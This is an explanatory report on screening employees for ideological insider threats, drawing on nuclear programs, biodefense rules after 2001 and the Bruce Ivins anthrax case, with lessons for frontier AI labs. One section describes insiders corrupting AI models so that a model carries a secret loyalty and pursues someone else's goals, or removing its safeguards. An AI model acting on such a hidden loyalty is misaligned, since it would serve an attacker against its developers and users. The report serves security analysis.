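# Screening staff for ideological insiders: lessons from biodefense and nuclear programs for frontier AI labs

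## What an ideological insider is and what screening tries to do

An insider is a person with authorized access to a dangerous material, system or secret, such as a technician who grows anthrax bacteria, a guard at a plutonium store or an engineer who can open the files of an unreleased AI model. Most insiders never use that access to do harm. The few who do are hard to stop because fences and locks are designed to keep out people without access. US nuclear and chemical weapons programs built the first formal schemes for deciding whom to trust. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, Congress required checks on anyone who handles the most dangerous pathogens. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now face a similar problem.

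An ideological insider is someone who would misuse their access mainly to serve a belief or cause, rather than for money, out of personal grievance or under coercion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, lists three advantages insiders have over outsiders: access, authority over other staff, and knowledge of how the facility works (*Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, 2020). An insider can pick the weakest target and the best moment, or spread a theft over months in amounts too small for instruments to detect. Contractors and visiting inspectors count as insiders too. Serious cases are rare, but *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn, 2017) found that insiders carried out or assisted nearly all the nuclear thefts and sabotage whose circumstances are known.

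### Five motives, and why they mix

Bunn, a nuclear policy analyst at Harvard, gives cases for each of the usual motives. His example of belief is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. It had followers in the police and the armed forces, and two members of an elite paratroop unit faced charges of warning it about a coming raid. Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of a Russian nuclear plant, acted for money. In 1992 he took home 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, a little at a time, because inflation was reducing the value of his salary and he wanted to buy a refrigerator.

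Bunn's example of grievance is Chelsea Manning, the US soldier who gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks. She was isolated in her unit, and she had a violent outburst at a meeting where she learned that she would lose her weekly day off. Three weeks later she began downloading the documents. An insider can also be coerced without having any flaw. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers, and the managers helped them take £26 million. Bunn's example of mental disturbance is Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist believed to have sent the anthrax letters, but Bunn warns that countless employees live with mental illness and never think of harming anyone.

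Insiders often have more than one motive. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, coded the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Of the 68 who began before 1980, 24 had more than one motive, compared with 45 of the 67 who began in 1990 or later. Herbig's category closest to belief is divided loyalties, a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts ahead of the United States. It was the leading motive for 24 people in the later group, 15 of whom also had another motive.

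One of Herbig's examples is Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who gathered US military information for China. She ranks his motives as money first, then loyalty to China, then the thrill of a double life. Such rankings are uncertain because her coders worked from published sources, not interviews, and she calls their judgments subjective. She also notes that spies tend to recast their motives more favorably once caught.

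*Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), an article in a CIA journal, explains the mixing as the result of three things acting together: a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity. In Wilder's account, these reinforce one another, since a difficult personality brings on crises and a crisis makes a bad opportunity look like relief. A belief might then justify the spying, while a debt or a humiliation determines when it happens. The crisis may be obvious to colleagues, like a looming bankruptcy, or hidden, like a silent rage. However, Wilder covers only self-serving spies and excludes those she calls heroic, so the account may fit sincere believers least well.

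So "ideological" is a matter of degree, and people usually apply the label after the event. An employer who looked only for dangerous beliefs would have missed Smirnov and the bank managers, and might well have missed Kuo.

### Belief, intention and act

Screening might look for a belief, an intention to act on it, or a past act. Some of these are much easier to observe than others.

Investigators can check records for past acts such as a conviction, a dismissal or an invented degree. Beliefs are visible only in part, through what a person has said, posted or joined, and a candidate who knows that a belief will count against them can keep quiet about it. Nobody can observe an intention directly. At best, others infer it from preparations or hear of it because the person confides in someone. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, considered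 whether psychological tests could reveal intentions. Its report *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) judged that identifying a person with malevolent intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible.

The select agents in that title are pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer US law restricts because they could do severe harm. The legal check on people who handle them, the FBI's Security Risk Assessment, mostly covers acts and legal status. It excludes, among others, people convicted of a serious crime, users of illegal drugs, and most nationals of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism. It comes closest to screening for belief when it excludes anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of knowing involvement with a terrorist group, though that is also a kind of conduct. The IAEA goes further by advising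 nuclear operators to look for "adherence to an ideology of concern", alongside debts, addictions and a desire for revenge, and suggests social media as one place to look.

Screening for beliefs is worthwhile only if beliefs predict actions, and research on terrorism suggests they predict them poorly. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) separate radical opinion from radical action and picture each as a pyramid, with many people at the base and few at the top. A person can be high on one and low on the other. They base the model on the observation that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them, while many people join in radical action without holding radical ideas. This observation is quoted in a summary of the same title from START, the research consortium that supported their work. McCauley and Moskalenko also describe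 a comparison by Bartlett, Birdwell and King of 58 terrorists inspired by al Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. Both groups distrusted government, hated their countries' foreign policy and felt shut out of society. The terrorists differed in that they loathed Western culture and understood Islam less deeply, while the radicals were more likely to have joined political protests.

*Bridging the gap between radical beliefs and violent behavior* (2025), a larger study, had a similar result. It covers 2,103 people involved in far-right, far-left or jihadist extremism in the United States. Stronger ideological commitment had almost no association with direct violence (an odds ratio of 1.02, where 1 means no association) or with joining a violent plot (0.95). Among jihadists, however, stronger commitment was associated with violence. Everyone in the data was already an extremist, so the result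 concerns degrees of commitment, not the difference between extremists and other people.

*Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) describes an attacker who showed signs of religious radicalization only two weeks before his attack, apparently after he had begun to plan it. The article recommends watching for warning signs in people's behavior instead of considering their beliefs.

Peels argued in 2025 that the link between belief and action is stronger than McCauley and Moskalenko allow. They replied in *Belief and Behavior in Radicalization* (2025) that explaining an act is different from predicting one. A belief may help explain why one person acted and still be useless for identifying that person beforehand, if thousands of others hold it and do nothing.

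It is uncertain how far these findings apply to insiders. A bombing takes weapons, nerve and usually comrades, while an insider may only need to depart slightly from their normal work. In the study of 2,103 extremists, commitment did correlate with civil disobedience (odds ratio 1.36). If leaking or copying files for a cause is psychologically closer to civil disobedience than to murder, belief could matter more among insiders than the terrorism research suggests, but none of these studies tested this possibility.

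### The parts of a personnel reliability program

A personnel reliability program checks people before they get access to dangerous materials and keeps checking them afterward. Most programs use some combination of the same components.

The cheapest screening method is a database check, which compares a person's name and fingerprints with government files. It can detect convictions, immigration problems and known terrorist ties, but only if an authority has already recorded them. A background investigation is broader. Investigators interview references and former employers and read financial and employment records, which can reveal false credentials, old misconduct, heavy debts or undisclosed foreign contacts. These findings are harder to interpret. NSABB noted that debt, infidelity or foreign contacts might expose someone to pressure, but that none of them shows the person would give in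 to it. The panel considered credit checks "essentially meaningless" as a measure of vulnerability because people who work with select agents range from graduate students to tenured professors.

Medical examinations can detect conditions that make the work unsafe. A battery of psychological tests often detects major mental illness but is much more likely to miss subtler problems. A drug test can detect recent use of the substances it covers, which helps in judging whether a worker is fit for a shift and whether someone might use a dependency to pressure them. The polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. An examiner infers deception from signs of bodily arousal, which nervousness can also cause in honest people.

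Peer reporting relies on colleagues to tell a supervisor when something seems wrong. It can detect signs that aren't in any file, such as a threat made over lunch or a sudden change of temper. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) expected most of these changes to come from a bereavement, a divorce or another temporary problem. It also worried that students would hesitate to report a senior scientist.

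Periodic renewal repeats the earlier checks every few years and can detect changes since the last round, though it may come too late. Bunn cites Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor who passed screening to inspect welds at a Belgian nuclear plant and later left to fight for the Islamic State. According to his family, he embraced the cause only after he got his clearance, and the change took months, not years.

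Even together, these measures can reduce the risk from insiders but cannot eliminate it, according to *Personnel Reliability*, a guidance page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

### Screening, monitoring and limits on access

Some of these parts belong to screening, which means deciding whether to grant a person access, and others to monitoring, which means watching how the person behaves once they have it. Boughalab's case is the standard argument for monitoring because, if his family is right, there was nothing for the first check to find.

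Unlike screening, limits on access do not depend on judging anyone's character. The IAEA recommends giving each person only the privileges that their work requires, dividing areas and information into compartments, and splitting duties so that no single insider can complete a malicious act. A rule that two people must be present for a sensitive task constrains insiders whether they act from ideology, greed or coercion. Coercing two people can still defeat the rule. The Northern Ireland bank had such a rule for its vault, so the thieves took two families hostage.

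Screening and monitoring both sort people, and any method of sorting people makes mistakes. A false positive is a harmless person whom a test flags as a threat, and a false negative is a real threat whom the test passes. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the test flags. The base rate is the share of the screened population who are real threats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work at a site and two of them would misuse their access. The base rate is two in a thousand. A test flags 31 people, one of whom is a real threat. Its sensitivity is one half, because it catches one of the two threats. The other 30 people it flags are false positives, and the threat it misses is a false negative. The employer does not know which of the 31 is the real threat. Much of the argument over screening is about how greatly false positives outnumber the threats caught when threats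 are rare.

### What an insider at an AI lab could do

An AI lab's main asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or supervision. An insider could also weaken the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, or corrupt its training so that it performs badly or behaves in ways the developer did not intend.

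Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) focuses on the corruption of models. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. In the worst form of subversion, the model has a secret loyalty and pursues someone else's goals across many situations without any special trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of this but might be soon. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, less likely than nation-states, and include ideologues in this group along with foreign recruits and people with a grievance. They single out executives because a senior leader can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as business.

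Ideological insiders at an AI lab could have opposite aims. A successionist, who believes it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, might want to remove a model's safeguards, while someone convinced that the lab is endangering the world might want to cripple the same model.

One reason lessons from nuclear and biodefense programs need adjusting for AI labs is that model weights can be copied without anything going missing. Nuclear material comes in discrete quantities, so a careful count can reveal a theft, although Smirnov's thefts went unnoticed at his plant for months. Pathogens are harder to account for, because a thief can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. If a lab doesn't notice its weights being copied, it may not learn of the theft until the model turns up somewhere else.

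The other is that private firms do most frontier AI development. Reliability programs began in federal weapons research that was, in NSABB's phrase, "born classified", where strict security was part of the job. NSABB doubted that a full reliability program would suit even university laboratories, where open collaboration is customary and talented researchers can choose another field. AI companies largely design their own vetting, and competitors would gladly hire the people they vet.

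## The case of Bruce Ivins and the 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of powdered anthrax spores to news organizations in New York and Florida and to two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five of them died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. After seven years the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax since 1980 at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), a biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

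Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court ever tested the evidence against him. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), titled after the FBI's code name for the case, is the fullest public account of that evidence, but it presents only the prosecution's side.

### The search for the sender

The letters carried the date of the September 11 attacks and slogans such as "Death to America" and "Allah is great", so investigators at first looked partly for ideologues. They made preliminary inquiries into 1,040 people and investigated more than 400 of them in depth. The Department of Justice describes 18 people who came under scrutiny in the first years, most of them scientists. At least seven had drawn suspicion for supposed hostility to the United States or supposed links to al-Qaeda. An anonymous letter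 had accused one researcher of strong anti-American feelings, and articles by another researcher had turned up in an al-Qaeda training camp. Investigators cleared all 18 and came to see the slogans as a disguise.

Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999, had a much harder time clearing his name. Eight people named him to the FBI in the first four months. He had boasted to co-workers that he knew how to weaponize anthrax, and he had commissioned a study of how an anthrax letter would work. His slides for training exercises showed a similar attack. Two days before each mailing he had refilled a prescription for Cipro, then the only drug approved for inhaled anthrax. When agents searched his apartment in June 2002, they found instructions for producing anthrax and a powder that imitates it. By August his status as a "person of interest" was widely known.

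All of this had an innocent explanation or led nowhere. Hatfill was taking the Cipro for a stubborn sinus and bronchial infection, and people in biodefense often drew up scenarios like his. Investigators finally cleared him after using laboratory work to trace the spores to a batch kept in rooms he had never been able to enter. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for more than $5 million. The people who named him had reported their suspicions, as colleagues and acquaintances are expected to do under peer reporting, but they were wrong about him.

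### The evidence against Ivins

Ivins had made the batch, called RMR-1029, in October 1997 by combining spores from another Army site with some of his own, and he kept it in a flask in his laboratory's cold room. When technicians grew spores from the letters, a few colonies had an unusual color and texture. Scientists traced these differences to genetic mutations and developed tests for four of the mutations. They tested 1,070 samples, collected from every laboratory known to hold the Ames strain, the type of anthrax in the letters. Eight samples had all four mutations, and all eight came from RMR-1029.

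The evidence traced the spores to a flask but did not identify who had used it. Fourteen people could enter the rooms where the flask was kept in September and October 2001. As many as 377 people may have had access if the count goes back to 1997 and includes a second building where staff sometimes used the spores, though some people may have been counted twice. A commercial laboratory in the Midwest also had some of the spores. The Department of Justice says it ruled out everyone but Ivins by checking alibis, door records, laboratory notebooks and technical skill.

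Ivins stood out in the door records. From January through July 2001, he spent less than nine hours in the anthrax suite outside normal working hours. His after-hours time there rose to more than 31 hours in September alone, then fell to 16 in October and three in December. On each of the three nights before the first mailing window, he was alone in the suite for more than two hours. He said he went there to escape a difficult home life, but his emails from those weeks described it as improving. He had a partial excuse for a few of the later nights, when he was checking on mice for a colleague's experiment.

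His conduct during the investigation added to the suspicion. In February 2002 he submitted a sample of RMR-1029 that matched the letters, but the FBI's repository rejected it because he had used the wrong kind of tube. The replacement sample he submitted in April had none of the four mutations. FBI scientists later drew 30 samples from the flask, and every one had at least three of them. Ivins suggested that he might have picked a single colony, as he usually did, which would miss the mutations, but an agent's notes show that he had attended a meeting where his supervisor warned against doing that. He also told an anthrax expert that his laboratory lacked the skill and equipment to make spore powder, although he had ordered a freeze-dryer and taught others to use it.

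Investigators reinterpreted some of the evidence once Ivins became the suspect. He passed a polygraph in 2002. Years later, after investigators learned that he had been taking psychiatric drugs at the time, two examiners reviewed the results and saw "classic" signs that he had used tricks to beat the test. The first examiner may have lacked the training to notice them, as the Department of Justice argues. Knowing whose results they were reading may also have influenced the later examiners.

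No fingerprint, fiber or DNA connected Ivins to the letters, and investigators found nothing placing him at the mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, where the sender posted them. The mailbox was about 175 feet from a building with an office of Kappa Kappa Gamma, a sorority he had been obsessed with since a member turned him down in college. He had driven for hours to look at its houses and had burgled two of them. The mailbox's location is a striking coincidence if he was innocent, but it is circumstantial evidence.

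### What the laboratory science could prove

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to review the science used in its investigation. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, before the review was finished. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) assessed the methods and data, but not how much they proved against any suspect. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee's chair, Alice Gast, described the science as consistent with the FBI's conclusions but "not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work.

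*FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire* (2011), a post on the blog emptywheel, quotes two of the committee's findings against the government. One was that the flask RMR-1029 could not have been the immediate source of the letter spores, because someone would have had to grow new spores from it first. This weakens the government's case less than it might seem, since the Justice Department had itself described the letter spores as a later growth from the flask.

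More seriously, the committee also found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the sender needed or how long the work took. It could have taken two or three days or several months. The Justice Department had ruled out some people partly because they lacked the skill, and it had treated Ivins's evenings in the suite as the time he needed. Those arguments might still be right, but they rest on the opinions of individual experts, not on measurements of the spores.

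In 2014, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the genetic tests. It found that the FBI's contractors had generally validated their tests, but that the FBI had not given them a common validation framework or established how much statistical confidence to place in a match. A basic difficulty was that scientists knew too little about how often the mutations they looked for arise independently when laboratories grow the bacteria. GAO took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

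The scientific evidence makes it plausible that the letter spores descended from those in the flask. The case against Ivins himself also depends on door records, alibis and judgments about his behavior, which is why his motives and mental state became so important.

### Was the motive ideological?

The Department of Justice thought Ivins mailed the letters to save his life's work. In 2001 the anthrax vaccine he was helping to fix kept failing its potency tests, and critics blamed it for illnesses among veterans of the first Gulf War. Managers were considering moving him to another disease, and one remembered him protesting, "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do." He also felt abandoned by two women he had worked with and relied on emotionally. Within months of the letters, regulators approved the vaccine and his program revived.

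A panel of behavioral experts who later studied Ivins's records put more weight on his feelings. In a passage quoted by emptywheel, the panel listed revenge, "a desperate need for personal validation", career preservation and professional redemption, and loss as motives. It suggested that Daschle had angered Ivins in June 2001 with a letter raising concerns about the vaccine. The public summary gives no comparable reason for choosing Leahy.

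The FBI did at one stage suggest a motive based on belief, namely that Ivins had picked the senators because they were Catholics who supported abortion rights. As emptywheel points out, this theory relied mainly on his wife's views. Ivins himself had arranged for $50,000 of his estate to go to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, if his family did not cremate him. The Justice Department left the theory out of its 2010 account.

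If Ivins sent the letters, he was mainly an insider with a grievance and a career to rescue, and only marginally an ideological one. Nearly everything in the proposed motives concerns his own standing, resentments and losses. The closest he had to a cause was the anthrax vaccine. In March 2008 he wrote that he missed feeling that the laboratory's work was "worthwhile for our soldiers". A person who sincerely believed the country was neglecting the anthrax threat might have seen the letters as a way to prove it.

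A check on Ivins's beliefs would probably have found little. Agents recovered 68 letters he had written to politicians and news organizations, usually about politics, but many harmless citizens write such letters. The case is still relevant to ideological insiders because a warning about beliefs, like one about mental state, has to get from the therapist, friend or colleague who notices something to whoever controls access.

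### Which signs there were, and who knew

The expert panel's report is the main attempt to trace that route. In July 2009 Royce Lamberth, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorized a study of Ivins's mental health and its lessons for preventing future attacks, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The Justice Department had asked for the study. The panel's nine members were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two American Red Cross officials, according to the Associated Press's *Panel* (2011). Gregory Saathoff, a University of Virginia psychiatrist, chaired it.

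The panel read the FBI's investigative files and hundreds of pages of sealed medical records going back to 1978. It published 285 pages in March 2011, with the most sensitive medical details blacked out. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that the panel did not try to profile a typical bioterrorist, and that none of its members believed such a profile exists.

Most of the entries below come from the Department of Justice. Those about Ivins's medical history and forms come mainly from Associated Press and ABC News (2011) accounts of the panel's report. The information about the 1987 form comes from a second blog post, emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011).

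| Date | Sign | Who knew | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to early 1980s | Stole a fellow researcher's notebooks and burgled two sorority houses | Apparently nobody at the time; he later told therapists about break-ins | He mailed back the notebooks and a stolen ritual book anonymously or with a false story |
| 1978–1979 | Revealed what the panel called a dangerous side to a psychiatrist | The psychiatrist | He named her on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records |
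| From 1980 | Left his psychiatric history off annual medical forms | His psychiatrists | He had signed privacy waivers, but nobody used them to check |
| 1987 | Put question marks beside some questions on a form | Officials who handled the form | Army investigators did not follow up on conflicting information |
| 1999 | Read a colleague's email with a stolen password | Nobody | He admitted it only in 2008 |
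| 2000 | Wrote of "paranoid, delusional thoughts" | Two women he had worked with, a psychiatrist and a counselor | He confided in them as friends and was already getting treatment |
| 2000 | Plotted revenge involving poison | Mental health professionals | His psychiatric history did not reach the laboratory |
| August to October 2001 | Spent long evenings alone in the anthrax suite | Nobody, though the door system recorded them | He had permission to be there, and investigators analyzed the records only later |
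| October 2001 | Acted like a "manic basket case", in a colleague's words | Two colleagues | It was a private remark in an email between friends |
| December 2001 to April 2002 | Twice swabbed for anthrax without permission, the second time against orders | His supervisor, his division chief and Army investigators | The Army held a formal inquiry, but he kept his access |
| Early 2002 | The researcher whose notebooks he had stolen told the FBI he was obsessive and unstable | The FBI | He was helping the investigation as an expert, and he passed a polygraph that year |
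| Final months, 2008 | Drank heavily, got a black eye in a fall and talked to himself | Many colleagues | Many said nothing, though at least one told managers |
| July 9, 2008 | Told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers | Two therapists and the group | A therapist called the police, who took him to a hospital; it released him on July 24 |

He took an overdose two days after his release and died on July 29.

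Somebody knew about most of these signs, but usually that person had no duty to tell the Army or didn't realize the sign mattered. Ivins helped to keep what his therapists knew about his thoughts separate from what the Army knew about his access. The panel described him as careful even about what he told different therapists.

The Army was also slow to act on what it did know. It granted him a security clearance in September 2004, after the inquiry into his swabbing and after his former colleague had spoken to the FBI. An Army spokeswoman told the Associated Press that periodic reinvestigations were not required until 2009. The Army withdrew his access to the Ames strain in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house, and suspended him from all laboratories in March 2008, when he failed to report an accident promptly.

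The signs that reached the authorities were also hard to recognize as important. The FBI pursued more than 17,000 leads and tips before it focused on RMR-1029. One was a woman's complaint about a scientist's obsessive behavior, which investigators had to weigh against tips from eight people who named Hatfill.

### The panel's verdict and its critics

The panel concluded that Ivins's history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance in 1980 if officials had known about it, and that without a clearance he could not have worked with anthrax. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) quotes the panel as writing that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented". The panel recommended that the military require privacy waivers from people seeking or renewing a clearance, and that background investigators learn to recognize and pursue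 signs of mental illness. Its conclusions were awkward for the government because relatives of Robert Stevens, the photo editor who was the first to die, were already suing it for $50 million, as ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes.

The panel could not examine Ivins, who had been dead for a year when the judge authorized its work. Its members relied on other people's notes, which they read knowing what the FBI believed he had done. That knowledge makes a question mark on a 1987 form look sinister. The blog emptywheel agrees that the mark should have prompted concern at the time, but finds it odd that the panel treated it as significant only after his death.

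The critics' larger complaint is that the panel assumed Ivins was guilty. The panel said it had no predisposition on the question, yet its summary began by accepting the FBI's account of his means and opportunity, including claims about the spores that the National Research Council had just weakened. Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) suggested that the panel's review might be the closest substitute for a trial, but it was a poor one because nobody had the job of arguing that Ivins was innocent.

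Some panel members also had ties to the government or to one another. Saathoff had been an FBI consultant during the investigation. Jeff Kaye's *Psychologizing Bruce Ivins* (2011) argued that the panel was unlikely to contradict the FBI because too many members were beholden to security agencies. In a comment on emptywheel, Kaye added that Saathoff was president of the group that published the report and that the panel's vice-chair sat on its board. These ties make the panel's agreement with the FBI weaker as independent confirmation, though they don't show that the panel was wrong.

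The objections weaken some of the panel's claims more than others. Ivins was a bad choice to look after a flask of anthrax even if someone else mailed the letters, because he burgled houses, stalked a colleague and told therapists about plans to poison people. Some of that conduct came after he was hired, so it supports continued monitoring more than the claim about 1980. Whether a better check would have prevented the attacks, however, depends on his guilt and on whether investigators would have read the right records and understood them.

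The panel's prediction of what Ivins would have done next was even less well supported. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, quotes the panel's view that only his involuntary commitment in July 2008 had prevented a mass shooting. His threat was specific, and agents found ammunition and a bulletproof vest in his house. But the hospital staff who saw him judged that he was no danger to himself or others. They were wrong about the danger to himself, and nobody can know whether they were also wrong about the danger to others.

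### The people nobody counted

The Ivins case is good evidence of how institutions miss warnings, and most of it would hold even if he was innocent. Investigators had a psychiatrist's name and did not call her. Colleagues treated private alarm as gossip or a friend's trouble, and nobody looked at the records the door system collected. An employer can fix some of this without a profile of a dangerous person.

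The case cannot show how well the signs separate dangerous people from harmless ones, because the panel began with one man and worked backward. Measuring that would also require counting the other scientists at USAMRIID who took antidepressants, worked strange hours, quarreled with critics or sent odd emails but never hurt anyone, and no one made that count. The FBI's files give only a rough idea of how many harmless people look suspicious, because the people in them had already attracted attention. Still, hundreds of them looked suspicious enough for an in-depth investigation, and the FBI accused only one in the end.

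The signs also vary widely in frequency and seriousness. Work stress and antidepressant use are so common that a rule based on them would exclude many good scientists. A plan to poison someone is much rarer and more alarming, but usually only a therapist hears of it. If therapists had to report such plans to employers, some patients would stop mentioning them. In March 2001 Ivins wrote to a former colleague that an earlier therapist had wanted to have him jailed, and that he now felt he couldn't tell anyone about the things eating away at him.

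## Biodefense screening after 2001: rules, rejections and the dispute over expanding it

At the time of the 2001 anthrax letters, federal rules on dangerous pathogens mainly covered shipping. Laboratories had to register with the government and report each transfer if they sent or received a select agent, but not if they only stored one. Federal rules also did not specify who was barred from handling these agents. The Army had its own clearance system for people like Ivins, but universities could hire whomever they trusted.

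Congress changed this in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law in late October 2001, defined the "restricted persons" who may not have access to select agents. NSABB lists eight grounds for restriction. A person is restricted while under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and permanently after a conviction for one. The restriction also applies to fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people dishonorably discharged from the armed forces, and anyone whom an authority has "adjudicated as a mental defective" or committed to a mental institution. The last ground covers nationals of countries that sponsor terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

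The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required every facility that possessed or used select agents to register, whether or not it shipped them. It also added three grounds for denying a person access that require only reasonable suspicion by a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency: committing a federal crime of terrorism, knowing involvement with an organization that engages in terrorism or other intentional violence, and being an agent of a foreign power.

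The Security Risk Assessment applies both lists. CDC, the federal public health agency, published the first rules for it in December 2002. By November 2003 the Attorney General still needed more time to finish the assessments, so regulators began granting provisional access, according to a later Federal Register notice.

### How the Security Risk Assessment works

The employer first adds the worker to its registration, which generates an identification number for the FBI. The worker then fills in a form about any criminal history, illegal drug use, mental health history and dishonorable discharge. Naturalized citizens and permanent residents also give their country of birth and immigration status. A new applicant mails the form with two fingerprint cards to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group in West Virginia.

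The group searches criminal records, lists of wanted people, the terrorist watchlist, the no-fly list and FBI case files. For people born abroad, it also searches immigration databases. If a ground for refusal applies, the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, denies access. The assessment is an electronic records check, so normally nobody interviews the applicant or calls a former employer.

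The mental health ground for exclusion covers fewer people than its wording suggests. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains that it does not affect people with depression or bipolar disorder, people in voluntary treatment, or people who once admitted themselves to a hospital. Scientists at public meetings had feared that it would affect these groups.

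In other ways the check was harsher than a security clearance. Officials deciding on a clearance can consider how long ago an offense happened and how the person has behaved since. Under the Security Risk Assessment, officials could not weigh such factors, so an old conviction disqualified an applicant permanently. An appeal could only correct factual errors, though the National Research Council recommended considering the circumstances on appeal too.

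Checks continue after approval. The FBI gets an automatic notice if police arrest and fingerprint an approved person, and by 2009 it had begun comparing approved names with its databases about every six months. The employer's responsible official, who answers to the government for the laboratory's compliance, can withdraw access at any time.

Some federal laboratories added stricter programs of their own. NSABB studied several, including the Army's Biological Personnel Reliability Program, which was modeled on programs for nuclear and chemical weapons. Programs of this kind may add a security clearance, random drug tests and a review of complete medical records to most of the usual parts of a reliability program. A reliability program requires someone to judge what a divorce, a prescription or a bad reference means, whereas in the federal check an official compares a person with a list.

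### What 192 rejections could mean

By 2009 the government had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, or 0.6 percent. Of the rejected applicants, 58 appealed and 22 won. Appeals could only correct factual errors, so at least 22 of the 192 rejections, or about one in nine, were based on wrong information.

The rejection rate might be this low because the screen is too weak to catch dangerous people, or because employers turn away unsuitable people before the FBI checks them. NSABB favored the second explanation and took the low rate as evidence that institutions were already screening "extremely" well. It also acknowledged that people with something to hide might never apply, because they expect the check to find it.

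The National Research Council was more cautious. It pointed out that nobody knew how many candidates were high-risk, so the rejection rate could not show whether the process was flawed. This objection applies equally to NSABB's favorable reading and to the unfavorable one. If five of the 31,349 applicants had intended to steal a pathogen but had clean records, the FBI would have passed all five and still rejected 192.

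Employers could help separate the explanations by recording how many candidates they dropped before those candidates applied for access, and why. This would show the effect of employers' filtering. Deterrence is harder to measure because people who never apply leave no file. In any case, the rejections measure how many applicants were ineligible, and most of the grounds for ineligibility have little to do with wanting to spread disease.

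### The dispute over a national reliability program

After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, several official groups considered whether every laboratory with select agents should have a full reliability program. NSABB studied seven existing programs and in April 2009 held a public meeting that drew nearly 200 people. In a report published that May, it concluded that a national program was unnecessary "at this time".

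NSABB first described the person a laboratory would want as someone who has no felony convictions, terrorist ties or history of professional misconduct, is emotionally stable, takes safety rules seriously and isn't vulnerable to coercion. It thought these qualities were reasonable to want, but found some of them extremely hard to measure, and it was unclear whether they predicted insider threats. There were also no objective criteria for turning assessment results into a decision. At the public meeting, some people questioned whether a scientist who had breached scientific integrity was more likely to be an insider threat.

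The board also thought a national program might do harm. It expected some scientists to leave the field and feared that research would move to countries with looser rules, which would slow vaccine development in the United States. Strict measures might also isolate the remaining researchers from other scientists, which could make an insider attack more likely. The possible benefit was limited, because most select agents occur in nature and a determined attacker could look for them in soil or sick animals.

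NSABB's position also had weaknesses. It called the insider threat very likely small "based on history", less than a year after the FBI had blamed an insider for the anthrax letters. The government had not briefed it on the personnel side of that investigation, so it judged reliability measures without knowing the details of the most relevant case. Its working group included a retired general, a retired admiral and a retired judge, but most of the voting members were life scientists, whose field the measures would have burdened.

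The National Research Council reached similar conclusions about testing later in 2009. It found no "silver bullet" among the available tests and advised against relying on the polygraph. Integrity tests, which ask about a person's honesty and past conduct, looked more promising because they can predict theft and other misconduct at ordinary workplaces, but no research had linked their results to harm to national security. The committee also relayed industrial psychologists' warning that an employer who trusts a test may drop other safeguards. It was more open than NSABB to some extra checks and suggested considering drug tests for people who work with the most dangerous agents.

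The behavioral panel that studied Ivins reviewed evidence that NSABB had not seen, including his medical records. In 2011 it took a stricter position than NSABB, concluding that the military should require privacy waivers and follow up on signs of mental illness.

NSABB asked whether tests would identify the dangerous people among thousands of researchers, while the panel asked whether a proper reading of existing records would have stopped Ivins. Those records could have been enough to stop him even if tests would not identify dangerous people in general. A rule strict enough to exclude Ivins in 1980 because of his psychiatric history would also have excluded an unknown number of people who never hurt anyone. But NSABB's lack of evidence that the measures work does not show that they fail, because laboratory attacks are too rare for any reliability program to have built up a record of preventing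 them. The choice therefore depended largely on who should bear the burden of proof, and NSABB placed it on those who wanted more screening.

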